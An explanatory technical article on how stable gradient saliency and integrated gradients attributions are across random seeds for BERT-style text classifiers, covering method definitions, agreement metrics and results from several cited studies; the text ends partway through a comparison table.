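# How stable are gradient saliency and integrated gradients as explanations of text classifiers?

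## How do gradient saliency and integrated gradients score the words of a text?

Gradient saliency and integrated gradients (IG) are methods for explaining the output of a text classifier, a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative reviews. Both methods give each token (a word or piece of a word) a number, called an attribution, that represents how much the token contributed to the decision. Most software highlights the tokens with the highest attributions.

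The highlights can differ between classifiers that give the same answer. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of classifiers on the same sentences from film reviews, varying only the random starting values of the layers trained from scratch. One test sentence begins "at heart the movie is a deftly wrought suspense yarn" and continues "whose richer shadings work as coloring rather than substance". Both classifiers called it positive. For one, the six tokens with the highest gradient saliency were "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie". For the other, they were "heart", "##tly", "suspense", "at", "yarn" and "def". Only "at" and "yarn" appear in both lists. A reader who sees "coloring", "rather" and "substance" highlighted would think the classifier had relied on the reservation at the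 end of the sentence, while "heart", "suspense" and the two halves of "deftly" point to the praise at its start. For a sentence about "an infectious cultural fable", however, both classifiers had the same top five tokens in a different order.

### From tokens to class scores

A neural network computes with numbers, so the text must first be converted into them. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, breaking rarer words into pieces, which is how "deftly" became "def" and "##tly" (the hash signs mark the continuation of a word). The network then looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of several hundred numbers, so a text of $n$ tokens becomes $n$ vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Both methods start from derivatives with respect to the numbers in these vectors, because there is no derivative with respect to a word itself.

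The embeddings pass through an encoder, a stack of layers that turns them into vectors that also depend on the surrounding words. BERT, from Google, is the encoder in much of the research on this topic. A pooling step merges the token vectors into one, for example by averaging, and a classification head turns that one vector into a score for each class. These scores are the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function converts them into probabilities,

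$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k}},$$

and the class with the highest probability is the label.

Encoders such as BERT come pretrained, with weights already fitted on large amounts of text. To get a classifier, a developer puts a new head with random weights on top and continues training on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. Zafar and colleagues used a head with two fully connected layers, the first with 512 units. They tried training the head alone and training it along with the last two layers of the encoder, and kept the setting with the best validation accuracy. Before fine-tuning, the two classifiers in the film-review case therefore differed only in the head.

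### Gradient saliency

Write $f$ for the score under explanation, usually the logit or the probability of the predicted class. The gradient for token $i$ is

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

a vector with as many entries as the embedding. Each entry is the rate at which the score changes when one number of the embedding changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. A single backward pass through the network yields the gradients for all tokens at once.

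Gradient saliency came from image recognition. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied it to sentiment classifiers and justified it with a linear approximation. Close to the given text, $f(x) \approx w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is the gradient. In a linear model, an input's coefficient indicates its importance, and here the gradient takes the place of the coefficient.

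This leaves hundreds of numbers per token where the user wants one. As Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, note, applications to language need some scheme for combining the scores of the embedding dimensions. Such a rule is a reduction, and there are two common ones. The L2 norm takes the length of the gradient vector:

$$s_i = \lVert g_i \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j g_{ij}^2}.$$

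The dot product multiplies the gradient by the embedding, entry by entry, and adds up the results:

$$s_i = g_i \cdot x_i = \textstyle\sum_j g_{ij}\, x_{ij}.$$

The dot product, also known as gradient times input, can be positive or negative. Under the linear approximation, a token with a positive value raises the score and one with a negative value lowers it. The L2 norm is never negative, so a high value shows that the score is sensitive to the token but not whether the token supports the label or counts against it.

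There is a reason for the dot product beyond convenience. Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, represented each word as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary. Multiplying that list by the table of embeddings gives the word's embedding. If one differentiates through this multiplication with respect to the 1, the result is exactly the dot product of gradient and embedding. So the score is the rate at which the output changes as one turns the word's presence up or down. (Denil and colleagues differentiated the training loss rather than a class score, and then discarded the sign.)

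The two reductions can score the same token very differently. Take a token with the two-number embedding $(0.4, -0.3)$ and the gradient $(0.3, 0.4)$. The gradient's L2 norm is 0.5, but its dot product with the embedding is $0.12 - 0.12 = 0$. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example from a BERT classifier, whose gradients rank the token "eastwood" highest in a film-review sentence under the L2 norm and lowest under the dot product.

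In a two-class model with a single logit $f$, gradient saliency ranks the tokens the same way whether it uses the logit or the probability. The probability is $p = \sigma(f)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, so its gradient is the logit's gradient multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which is the same for every token. IG's ranking can change because IG uses gradients from many points, and this factor differs between them. In experiments with two-class models, Bastings and colleagues found that IG was the only gradient method for which the choice made a large difference.

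### Saturation

A gradient describes the immediate neighbourhood of one input, and a network can be flat there even though the input matters a great deal. Consider a toy classifier with two inputs,

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2),$$

at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. One can think of the inputs as two words of praise, either of which is enough for the full score. The sum is 2, well above the ceiling of 1, so a small change to either input leaves the output at 1. The gradient is $(0, 0)$, and gradient times input is $(0, 0)$ too. Yet without both words the output would be 0. This is saturation. Deleting one word at a time does not reveal it either, since $f(0,1) = f(1,0) = 1$. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a small network with the same pattern to argue against both gradients and one-at-a-time deletion.

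Real networks are rarely perfectly flat, so gradient saliency still ranks the words, but the ranking reflects whatever slope remains. Li and colleagues found a related failure in a simple recurrent network that correctly classified "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative. Gradient saliency scored "I hate the movie" as unimportant and the clause about the plot as important, even though the same network confidently labelled that clause positive when it stood alone. They concluded that first derivatives only roughly approximate each word's contribution and may not suffice for highly non-linear models.

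### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed to collect gradients along a whole path instead of at one point. The path is a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, an uninformative input such as all-zero vectors, to the actual text $x$. For entry $j$ of token $i$'s embedding,

$$\mathrm{IG}_{ij}(x) = (x_{ij} - x'_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\, d\alpha .$$

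At $\alpha = 0$ the network receives the baseline input, at $\alpha = 1$ the text, and in between a blend of the two, which for text is generally a set of vectors that belong to no actual words. In practice one replaces the integral by a sum over $m$ steps:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{ij}(x) \approx (x_{ij} - x'_{ij}) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m} (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{ij}} .$$

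Integrated gradients computes the gradient at $m$ blends of the baseline input and the text, averages these gradients, and multiplies the average, entry by entry, by the difference between the text and the baseline. Summing the products over the entries $j$ of a token's embedding gives that token's attribution. The attribution depends on the baseline and, to a lesser degree, on $m$.

In the toy classifier, with the baseline input $(0, 0)$, the path runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the sum of the inputs is $2\alpha$. The output rises until $\alpha = \tfrac12$, and both partial derivatives are 1 before that point and 0 after it. The average derivative is therefore $\tfrac12$ for each input, and multiplying by the distance $1 - 0$ gives attributions of $(0.5, 0.5)$. They sum to 1, which is the change in output from $f(0,0) = 0$ to $f(1,1) = 1$. The approximation can give a smaller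 total. With $m = 5$, only two of the five points fall where the derivatives are 1, so each input gets 0.4 and the total is 0.8.

### The axioms behind IG

Sundararajan and colleagues designed IG to satisfy formal requirements because every experimental test they could think of could not separate faults in the explanation method from faults in the model. Three of these requirements matter here.

Completeness means that the attributions sum to the output for the text minus the output for the baseline input:

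$$\sum_{i,j} \mathrm{IG}_{ij}(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. The rate at which $f$ changes along the path is the sum of all the partial derivatives, each multiplied by its $x_{ij} - x'_{ij}$, and integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change. Completeness is also a practical check, since more steps are needed if the attributions don't sum to the change in output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution a definite meaning as a share of the output change. Token scores keep that meaning only if each one is the sum of the token's entries. Zafar and colleagues applied the L2 norm to IG as well, so their scores have no sign and no longer sum to the change in output.

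Sensitivity requires that if the text and the baseline input differ in a single feature and produce different outputs, that feature receives a non-zero attribution. Gradients violate this requirement. In the teaching slides *Analysis methods in NLP*, Potts works through the original counterexample, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ with baseline 0 and input 2. The output rises from 0 to 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so gradient times input is also zero. IG gives about 1. Any method that satisfies completeness also satisfies sensitivity, because it must attribute the whole difference in output to the one changed feature.

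Implementation invariance requires that two networks receive the same attributions if they give the same output for every possible input, even if their internal weights differ. Gradients meet this requirement because a derivative depends only on the function, and IG meets it because it is computed from gradients. The two classifiers in the film-review case gave the same label to that sentence, but their different gradients prove that they compute different functions, so their different highlights do not violate the axiom.

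There are other reasonable ways to divide the credit besides IG. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with the baseline $(0, 0)$, IG assigns the entire output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a feature's effect over all orders in which the features could be added, assigns $\tfrac12$ to each. Both answers are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one over the other somewhat subjective. They prove that IG is the only path method that always treats interchangeable features alike, but Sarpong and Commey (2026) observe in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

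### Methods that serve as comparisons

Studies of gradient saliency and IG usually test them next to other ways of scoring tokens:

- SmoothGrad adds random noise to the embeddings several times and averages the gradients of the noisy copies.
- KernelSHAP hides many subsets of the tokens, records the output for each, and estimates every token's Shapley value with a weighted linear regression.
- LIME also hides random subsets of tokens and fits a linear model to the outputs, with more weight on the altered texts that stay closest to the original.
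- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network, layer by layer, to the tokens, under rules that keep the total constant.
- Attention weights are the proportions in which a layer of the network mixes the vectors of different tokens, and some researchers read them directly as importance scores.

The methods differ widely in how much computation they need. For a text of 20 tokens, the KernelSHAP settings of Zafar and colleagues require 2,088 altered texts, while their version of IG requires 50 gradient computations and gradient saliency requires one. Some of the largest experiments on random seeds use LRP. Shrikumar and colleagues report that the original LRP rules, without later corrections for numerical stability, equal gradient times input up to a scaling factor. Sarpong and Commey state a similar equivalence for ReLU networks without bias terms.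 BERT is not such a network, so a result about LRP on BERT is at best indirect evidence about gradients. LRP also lacks implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that have identical outputs but receive different LRP attributions.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model computed, and plausible if it convinces a human reader. According to Bastings and colleagues, highlights that are only plausible can help people who annotate texts, but a developer looking for a fault in a classifier needs faithful ones. In the film-review case, "suspense" and "deftly" are more plausible reasons for a positive label than "substance" and "rather". But a classifier may well have relied on "rather", and then a list that left it out would be less faithful, even if it looked more convincing.

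Stability is a separate property: how little the attributions change when something changes that should not matter. Sarpong and Commey define it for small changes to the input, as a limit on how far the attributions may move relative to how far the input moves. Stability can also refer to changes of random seed or of a method's settings. These need separate measurements, because a method may be stable under one and not under another. A rule that always scores tokens by their length would be perfectly stable under every change of seed, but it would give no information about the classifier. Two classifiers may also use different words to reach the same label, and faithful explanations of them must then differ.

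## How is agreement between two explanations measured?

Two classifiers' attributions should differ if one classifier is clearly better or if they give a text different labels. Researchers have to rule out both cases before they can measure the effect of the random seed alone. The seed is the number that determines the random choices in training: the starting weights of the new layers, the order of the examples, and which units dropout switches off at each step.

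### Equivalent models and concordant inputs

Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, to separate news articles from opinion pieces. They did this 200 times with the same 8,000 articles and a new seed each time. Accuracy on 1,000 test articles ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. They call a group of models equivalent if its best accuracy $a$ and its worst accuracy $b$ do not differ significantly, which they check with

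$$z = \frac{|a-b|}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}, \qquad p = \frac{a+b}{2},$$

where $n$ is the number of test texts. A $z$ above 1.96 counts as a real difference. For all 200 models $z$ is about 5, so they are not equivalent. The 100 most accurate models range from 95.4% to 96.6%. Here $p = 0.96$, the denominator is about 0.0062, and $z \approx 0.012/0.0062 \approx 1.94$, so this group passes, but only just. (The paper prints a p-value of 0.32 for it, whereas the formula gives about 0.026, against a cut-off of 0.025.)

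The result depends on the size of the test set. With 10,000 test articles and the same accuracies, $z$ would be about 6.1 and the group would fail. "Equivalent" therefore means only that the accuracies on this test set are no good reason to prefer one model over another. The models may still compute different functions, since two classifiers with 96% accuracy can be wrong about different articles.

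For this reason Bogaert and colleagues compare explanations only on concordant inputs, texts to which all the compared models give the same label. Otherwise, one explanation might be about the score for "news" and the other about the score for "opinion". Zafar and colleagues apply the same restriction, and describe their pairs of classifiers, which agreed on 88% to 98% of the test texts, as almost functionally equivalent. Agreement on labels is a good deal weaker than the condition in implementation invariance, because even on a concordant text one classifier may give the label a probability of 0.51 and the other 0.99. Requiring 100 models to agree also excludes the texts that they label differently, so the measured stability applies mainly to the clearer cases.

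Measured agreement also depends on how the models are produced. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports how often adjacent tokens swap places when ranked by attention weight in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Among ten copies with random noise added to their attention weights, 88% of 59 token pairs were unstable. Among five models fine-tuned with different seeds, the figure was 14.5%. The evidence is preliminary and concerns attention rather than gradients, but the large gap suggests that noisy copies are a poor substitute for retrained models.

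### Overlap of the top tokens

Users usually see only the highlighted tokens, so the simplest measures compare these. Let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of the top $K$% of tokens in two explanations. Then

$$\text{Jaccard@}K\% = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The value is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. If each set has $k$ tokens and they share $m$, it equals $m/(2k-m)$. In the film-review sentence about the "deftly wrought suspense yarn", the two lists of six tokens share "at" and "yarn", which gives $2/10 = 0.2$. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) defines feature agreement as $m/k$, which gives $2/6 \approx 0.33$ for the same lists, so values from the two measures are not interchangeable.

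How low is 0.2? Suppose both explanations picked a quarter of the tokens at random. Each token in the first list would have a one in four chance of being in the second, so the lists would share about $k/4$ tokens, and

$$\text{Jaccard@}25\% \approx \frac{k/4}{2k - k/4} = \frac{1}{7} \approx 0.14.$$

This is an approximation, because the average of a ratio is not exactly the ratio of the averages. For lists of six out of 24 tokens, the exact average is 0.15, and nearly half of random pairs of lists share at least two tokens. So for that one sentence, chance alone would often produce as much overlap as there is between the two classifiers.

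Zafar and colleagues found a value of roughly 0.5 for IG with BERT on such sentences. For a single pair of lists, 0.5 means that they share two thirds of their tokens, which is far from random but also far from identical. As a mean over many texts, 0.5 could also come from perfect agreement on half of them and none on the rest.

The overlap expected by chance depends on $K$. If each list contains a fraction $q$ of the tokens, two random lists have an overlap of about $q/(2-q)$, or 0.05 for the top 10% and 0.11 for the top 20%. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (Madhyastha and Jain, 2019) uses the top 20% and reports the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the overlap, as a percentage. On this scale, 0 is perfect agreement and random lists score about 89.

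Two explanations may overlap more than random lists would simply because both rank punctuation or rare words highly. Zafar and colleagues therefore add a second baseline, the overlap between the explanations of a trained classifier and those of one whose head has fresh random weights. If the explanations of two trained classifiers overlap no more than this, the overlap is not evidence that training led the classifiers to rely on the same features.

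### Order and size of the scores

Jaccard ignores the order of the top tokens. For the sentence about "an infectious cultural fable", the top five tokens are "fable", "infectious", "cultural", "balance", "an" for one classifier and "cultural", "balance", "infectious", "fable", "an" for the other. Both lists contain the same tokens, so Jaccard is 1. Rank agreement is only $1/5$, because only "an" has the same position in both. Rank agreement is one of six measures in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), four of which use only the top tokens. The strictest of those four, signed rank agreement, also requires a shared token to have the same sign in both explanations.

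Correlations use all the tokens. For scores $a_i$ and $b_i$ with means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, the Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}.$$

Pearson's correlation runs from $-1$ to 1, and unrelated scores give about 0. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to the ranks instead of the scores. Within the five "fable" tokens, Spearman's correlation is only 0.1.

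Relative entropy treats the scores as a probability distribution over the tokens. Madhyastha and Jain get one from gradients by taking absolute values and dividing by their total. For two such distributions $P$ and $Q$,

$$H = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i},$$

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

These measures can give very different results for the same pair of explanations. For example, the four tokens of a text might have the scores $(0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1)$ for one classifier and $(0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1)$ for another, with only the first two scores swapped.

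| Measure | These two explanations | Identical explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard, top token | 0 | 1 |
| Jaccard, top two tokens | 1 | 1 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.78 | 1 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.06 | 1 |
| Relative entropy (natural logarithm) | 0.44 | 0 |

For the Pearson correlation, both means are 0.25, the numerator is $0.01$ and the denominator is $0.17$, which gives about $0.06$. Depending on the measure, one could correctly report total disagreement, near-zero correlation, fairly good agreement or perfect agreement. The relevant measure depends on the use. The first row is relevant to someone who wants the single most important word, while the second is enough for someone who highlights two words and ignores the shading.

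Pearson can also overstate agreement. Suppose the four tokens of a text score $(10, 1, 2, 3)$ for one classifier and $(10, 3, 2, 1)$ for another, and the first token is a full stop. The Pearson correlation is 0.92, although the classifiers rank the other three tokens in opposite order. The Spearman correlation is 0.2. One or two extreme scores can therefore make the explanation of a long text look very stable under Pearson.

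Relative entropy changes if one swaps $P$ and $Q$, and it becomes infinite if $Q$ is zero for a token where $P$ is not. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. Neither measure distinguishes scores that differ only in sign, because taking absolute values removes the signs. For example, gradient-times-input scores of $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, -0.5)$ become identical.

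### Comparing many seeds at once

Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, correlated the scores from two fine-tuning runs on each dataset. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, object that this uses only two seeds and does not ensure that the models are equivalent or the inputs concordant. The earlier CamemBERT experiment had 100 explanations of each text. The researchers joined 50 into one long vector and the other 50 into a second, correlated the two, and repeated this for 10,000 different vectors to get a confidence interval. This gives one number per text, which does not show whether a few seeds are outliers or all of them differ.

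*Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* starts from a table with one row for each of $m$ seeds and one column for each of $n$ words, where $a_{s,w}$ is the score that the explanation of model $s$ gives to word $w$. The scores in the experiments come from LRP, but the measures work for any method that gives each word a number. Three of them go back to Bogaert and Standaert (2024), in *A Question on the Explainability of Large Language Models*:

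$$S = \operatorname{Var}_w\big(\operatorname{mean}_s a_{s,w}\big), \qquad N = \operatorname{mean}_w\big(\operatorname{Var}_s a_{s,w}\big), \qquad \mathrm{SNR} = \frac{S}{N}.$$

The signal $S$ is high when the mean explanation clearly separates some words from others. The noise $N$ is high when a typical word's score varies a lot between seeds. The fourth measure is the average, over all seeds, of each explanation's correlation with the mean explanation.

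The signal-to-noise ratio can be the same whether two explanations agree or disagree. Suppose that two seeds give four words the scores $(4,3,4,3)$ and $(2,1,2,1)$. The two explanations rank the words identically, and their correlation is 1. If the scores are instead $(4,1,2,3)$ and $(2,3,4,1)$, the correlation is $-0.6$. Each word has the same pair of values in both cases, so the mean explanation is still $(3,2,3,2)$, the signal is 0.25, the noise is 1 and the ratio is 0.25. The correlation with the mean does change, falling from 1 to 0.45.

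Correlation does not change when a constant is added to every score in an explanation. Adding 2 to every score of the first explanation in the agreeing pair and subtracting 2 from every score of the second gives $(6,5,6,5)$ and $(0,-1,0,-1)$. The correlation is still 1, but the noise rises from 1 to 9 and the ratio falls to about 0.03. This hardly matters to a user who only sees which words are darkest, but it can matter a lot for signed attributions, because the second word supports the label under one seed and counts against it under the other.

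Signal and noise have further problems. The signal is higher when the mean explanation has sharp peaks, so using it alone as a score relies on the unstated assumption that peaks make an explanation better. The noise is an average over words, so it doesn't show whether one word or all of them cause it. Both also depend on how many words each explanation marks. If each explanation marks $k$ of $n$ words with 1 and the rest with 0, random marking gives each word a variance of $q(1-q)$, where $q = k/n$. That is 0.25 when half the words are marked and about 0.05 when one in twenty is, so the shorter explanations look more stable even though both are random. The signal-to-noise ratio goes to infinity as the noise approaches zero, and it counts small errors in the estimated means as signal.

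Bogaert and colleagues therefore recommend the correlation with the mean for comparing texts, models or settings, and box plots of each word's scores for a closer look at a single text. However, the mean must not include the explanation being tested against it. In the example above, each explanation had a correlation of 0.45 with the mean only because it made up half of that mean. With $m$ unrelated explanations, this effect alone produces a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.32 for ten seeds. Tenfold cross-validation avoids this by computing the mean from 90% of the explanations, correlating each of the remaining 10% with it, and repeating until every explanation has been tested.

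This yields $m$ correlations $r_s$. To average them, the researchers first apply Fisher's transformation, $F_s = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+r_s}{1-r_s}$, which makes their distribution closer to normal. With $\bar F$ as the mean of these values and $\hat\sigma$ as their standard deviation, the interval

$$\left[\tanh\!\left(\bar F - \frac{2\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m}\right),\; \tanh\!\left(\bar F + \frac{2\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m}\right)\right]$$

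covers the average correlation with a confidence of about 95%. For example, 100 seeds with $\bar F = 0.87$ and $\hat\sigma = 0.3$ give an average of 0.70 and an interval from 0.67 to 0.73. More seeds narrow the interval, but they do not bring the explanations any closer together. The interval describes the average, and a single model can lie far outside it.

A correlation of 0.7 with the mean over seeds also overstates how well individual explanations agree. Averaging cancels much of the noise, so an explanation resembles the mean more than it resembles another explanation. If the scores of all seeds have the same spread and every pair of seeds has the same correlation $\rho$, the correlation with the mean of many seeds is about $\sqrt{\rho}$, so a value of 0.7 corresponds to only about 0.5 between two individual models.

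Agreement between explanations also does not have to reflect shared reasons. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained RoBERTa, another relative of BERT, to tell sentences with the name "John" from sentences in which a random word replaced it. No word identifies the second class, but a model's LRP explanations of sentences in that class still had a correlation of around 0.7 with the mean of the other models' explanations. Words at the beginning and end, and next to the replaced word, seemed to get higher scores on average. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) measures such preferences for positions and particular words. It uses one measure for how consistent they are between seeds and another, based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, for how far one attribution method departs from the rest.

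*Explanation Variability in Text Classification* (Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues, 2026) instead uses human readers as the standard of comparison, and finds that LRP explanations are not systematically more variable than the words that different people highlight. This comparison is useful for judging plausibility, but disagreement among people cannot show whether an explanation is faithful to a particular classifier.

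Finally, the mean explanation may not match that of any model. Suppose that half the seeds give $(1,0,0,0)$ and the other half give $(0,1,0,0)$. The explanations form two groups, identical within each group, that disagree about the most important word. Yet every explanation has a correlation of 0.58 with the mean, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, 0)$, which looks like moderate agreement. Box plots would show that the scores of the first two words vary, but not that one is high exactly when the other is low. Finding such groups requires comparing the explanations pair by pair or clustering them. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert leave open whether the explanations of their CamemBERT models form such groups.

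## How much do the attributions change when only the random seed changes?

Classifiers that differ only in their seed usually agree on most of their top-ranked tokens, but rarely on all of them. Zafar and colleagues report the most detailed results for gradient saliency and IG. In their experiments, the top-ranked 25% of tokens from two classifiers had an average overlap (Jaccard@25%) of 0.68 for gradient saliency and 0.56 for IG, compared with about 0.14 for random lists. For IG, the overlap ranged from 0.35 to 0.82, depending on the encoder and the dataset. The other studies use different models and measures, and several mainly test other attribution methods.

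### Networks trained from scratch

In 2019, Madhyastha and Jain tested two older kinds of network, a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM with an attention layer. A CNN applies filters to short runs of neighbouring words, and an LSTM reads the text word by word while updating an internal memory. They trained each kind with ten seeds on seven datasets and concluded that, on average, 40% to 60% of the most important units of the text differ between seeds.

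The paper measures differences with the Jaccard distance, so the 40% to 60% is probably on that scale, where two lists that each contain a random 20% of the tokens would be about 89% apart. If so, two lists of equal length share 75% of their tokens at a distance of 40% and 57% at a distance of 60%, so they differ less than a reader might assume from the reported range.

Most of this evidence is about attention weights. Madhyastha and Jain show gradient results only for CNNs on two binary datasets, SST (single sentences from film reviews, 19 words on average) and Diabetes (hospital records, 1,858 words on average). They chose SST because attention varied little between seeds there, and Diabetes because it varied a great deal. The gradients followed the same trend. LIME explanations also varied on the two datasets where they tried it. A larger experiment with 100 seeds measured only attention,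 so the 40% to 60% figure does not measure how much gradient saliency varies.

The ten models probably also differed in quality. On Diabetes, the CNNs had an average accuracy of 87.4% with a standard deviation of 2.26 points. With that spread, the best and worst of ten models are typically about 7 points apart. On the 1,614 test texts, that gap gives $z \approx 8.4$ in the equivalence test of Bogaert and colleagues, far above the cut-off of 1.96. For SST, the same estimate gives $z \approx 2.9$. Some of the variation in attributions, especially on the hospital records, may therefore be a difference between better and worse classifiers. Madhyastha and Jain proposed averaging the weights during training to make both accuracy and explanations more stable.

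### Two fine-tuning runs of BERT

Wu and Ong reached a more reassuring conclusion with BERT. They fine-tuned it on four sentiment datasets, repeated the training from different starting weights, and calculated the Pearson correlation between the two models' token scores:

| Dataset | Gradient saliency | Gradient times input | LRP | Attention tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 (film-review sentences) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
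| SemEval (tweets) | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| IMDb (full film reviews) | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Yelp-5 (restaurant reviews) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Attention tracing passes a score back through the layers using only the attention weights. The study does not include integrated gradients. Its version of gradient times input takes the L2 norm of the elementwise products, so its scores are never negative.

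Wu and Ong concluded that the starting weights have only a limited effect on the scores, and that the scores are less consistent for longer texts. The two gradient methods do at least as well as LRP on every dataset, and better than attention tracing.

The failure to check that the models were equivalent and predicted the same labels matters most for SST-5, which has five classes and on which their BERT model reached only 56.9% accuracy. Two such models can easily label the same sentence differently, and their gradients may then explain the scores of different classes.

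Wu and Ong also do not specify whether they correlated the tokens within each text or pooled the tokens of all texts. Pooling can produce a high correlation even when the models rank the tokens within each text differently. Suppose one model gives the three tokens of one text the scores $(9, 10, 11)$ and those of another $(1, 2, 3)$, while a second model gives them $(11, 10, 9)$ and $(3, 2, 1)$. Within each text the models rank the tokens in opposite order and the correlation is $-1$, but over all six tokens it is 0.92, because both models give the first text higher scores. Gradients vary in size from text to text, so some of the agreement in the table could come from pooling.

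### Four datasets and four encoders

Zafar and colleagues compared only the top tokens, and only on texts to which both classifiers gave the same label. Their datasets were financial headlines with three sentiment classes, sentences from film reviews, full film reviews, and biographies to be sorted into 28 professions. The encoders were BERT, RoBERTa and their smaller versions, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa. Test accuracies for the 16 combinations of dataset and encoder were between 82% and 95%.

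For each combination, they trained one classifier and then a second with the same settings but new starting weights in the head. They computed explanations for 1,000 randomly chosen test texts per dataset, using the L2 norm for both methods and the embedding of the unknown-word token as the baseline input for IG. The table gives the average Jaccard@25% between the two classifiers, with gradient saliency first and IG second:

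| Dataset | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial headlines | 0.65 / 0.46 | 0.52 / 0.35 | 0.77 / 0.68 | 0.67 / 0.51 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.63 / 0.53 | 0.53 / 0.37 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 0.63 / 0.50 |
| Full film reviews | 0.72 / 0.65 | 0.47 / 0.36 | 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.72 / 0.68 |
| Biographies | 0.76 / 0.49 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.81 / 0.73 | 0.75 / 0.68 |

IG was less stable than gradient saliency in 15 of the 16 cases. SmoothGrad averaged 0.67, no better than gradient saliency. KernelSHAP averaged 0.65, but it draws random subsets of tokens, so part of its disagreement may come from the sampling. Gradient saliency and IG involve no random choices once their settings are fixed, so the differences in the table come entirely from the classifiers.

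How often two classifiers gave the same label was a poor predictor of how much their attributions overlapped. On full film reviews, the two RoBERTa classifiers gave the same label to 97% of the texts, but the overlap between their attributions was only 0.47 for gradient saliency and 0.36 for IG. The two DistilBERT classifiers also agreed on 97% of the labels, and their overlaps were 0.78 and 0.82.

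The encoder seems to make a large difference. DistilBERT had the highest overlap on every dataset with both methods, and RoBERTa had the lowest in all but one comparison. But differences in tuning may confound this result. Zafar and colleagues tuned the last two encoder layers for some combinations and only the head for others, and they don't report which. Where they tuned only the head, the two classifiers had identical encoders, which could make their explanations more alike.

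Text length did not consistently have the effect that Wu and Ong saw. IG's average overlap was 0.63 on full film reviews and 0.53 on single sentences from film reviews, although the full reviews were about twelve times as long.

Each cell in the table comes from a single pair of classifiers, so its average over 1,000 texts is fairly precise for that pair but doesn't measure how much another pair would differ. The average over all 16 combinations is more dependable than any single cell. The experiment probably also leaves out some of the variation developers would see after retraining. It changed only the starting weights of the head, whereas an ordinary change of seed also changes the order of the examples and the dropout masks. Many developers also fine-tune the whole encoder rather than at most two layers.

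### Comparison with an untrained head

Two trained classifiers can reasonably have different explanations if they really use different words. This is a less convincing excuse for failing the second test by Zafar and colleagues, which adds a copy of the first classifier with the same encoder and a random head. The explanations of the two trained classifiers should be much more similar to each other than to the copy's.

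They did not for gradient saliency. The table below shows the published overlaps, averaged over the four datasets. "Seeds" is the overlap between two trained classifiers, and "random" is the overlap between the first classifier and a copy of it with a random head.

| Encoder | Saliency: seeds | Saliency: random | IG: seeds | IG: random | KernelSHAP: seeds | KernelSHAP: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
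| BERT | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| RoBERTa | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| DistilBERT | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
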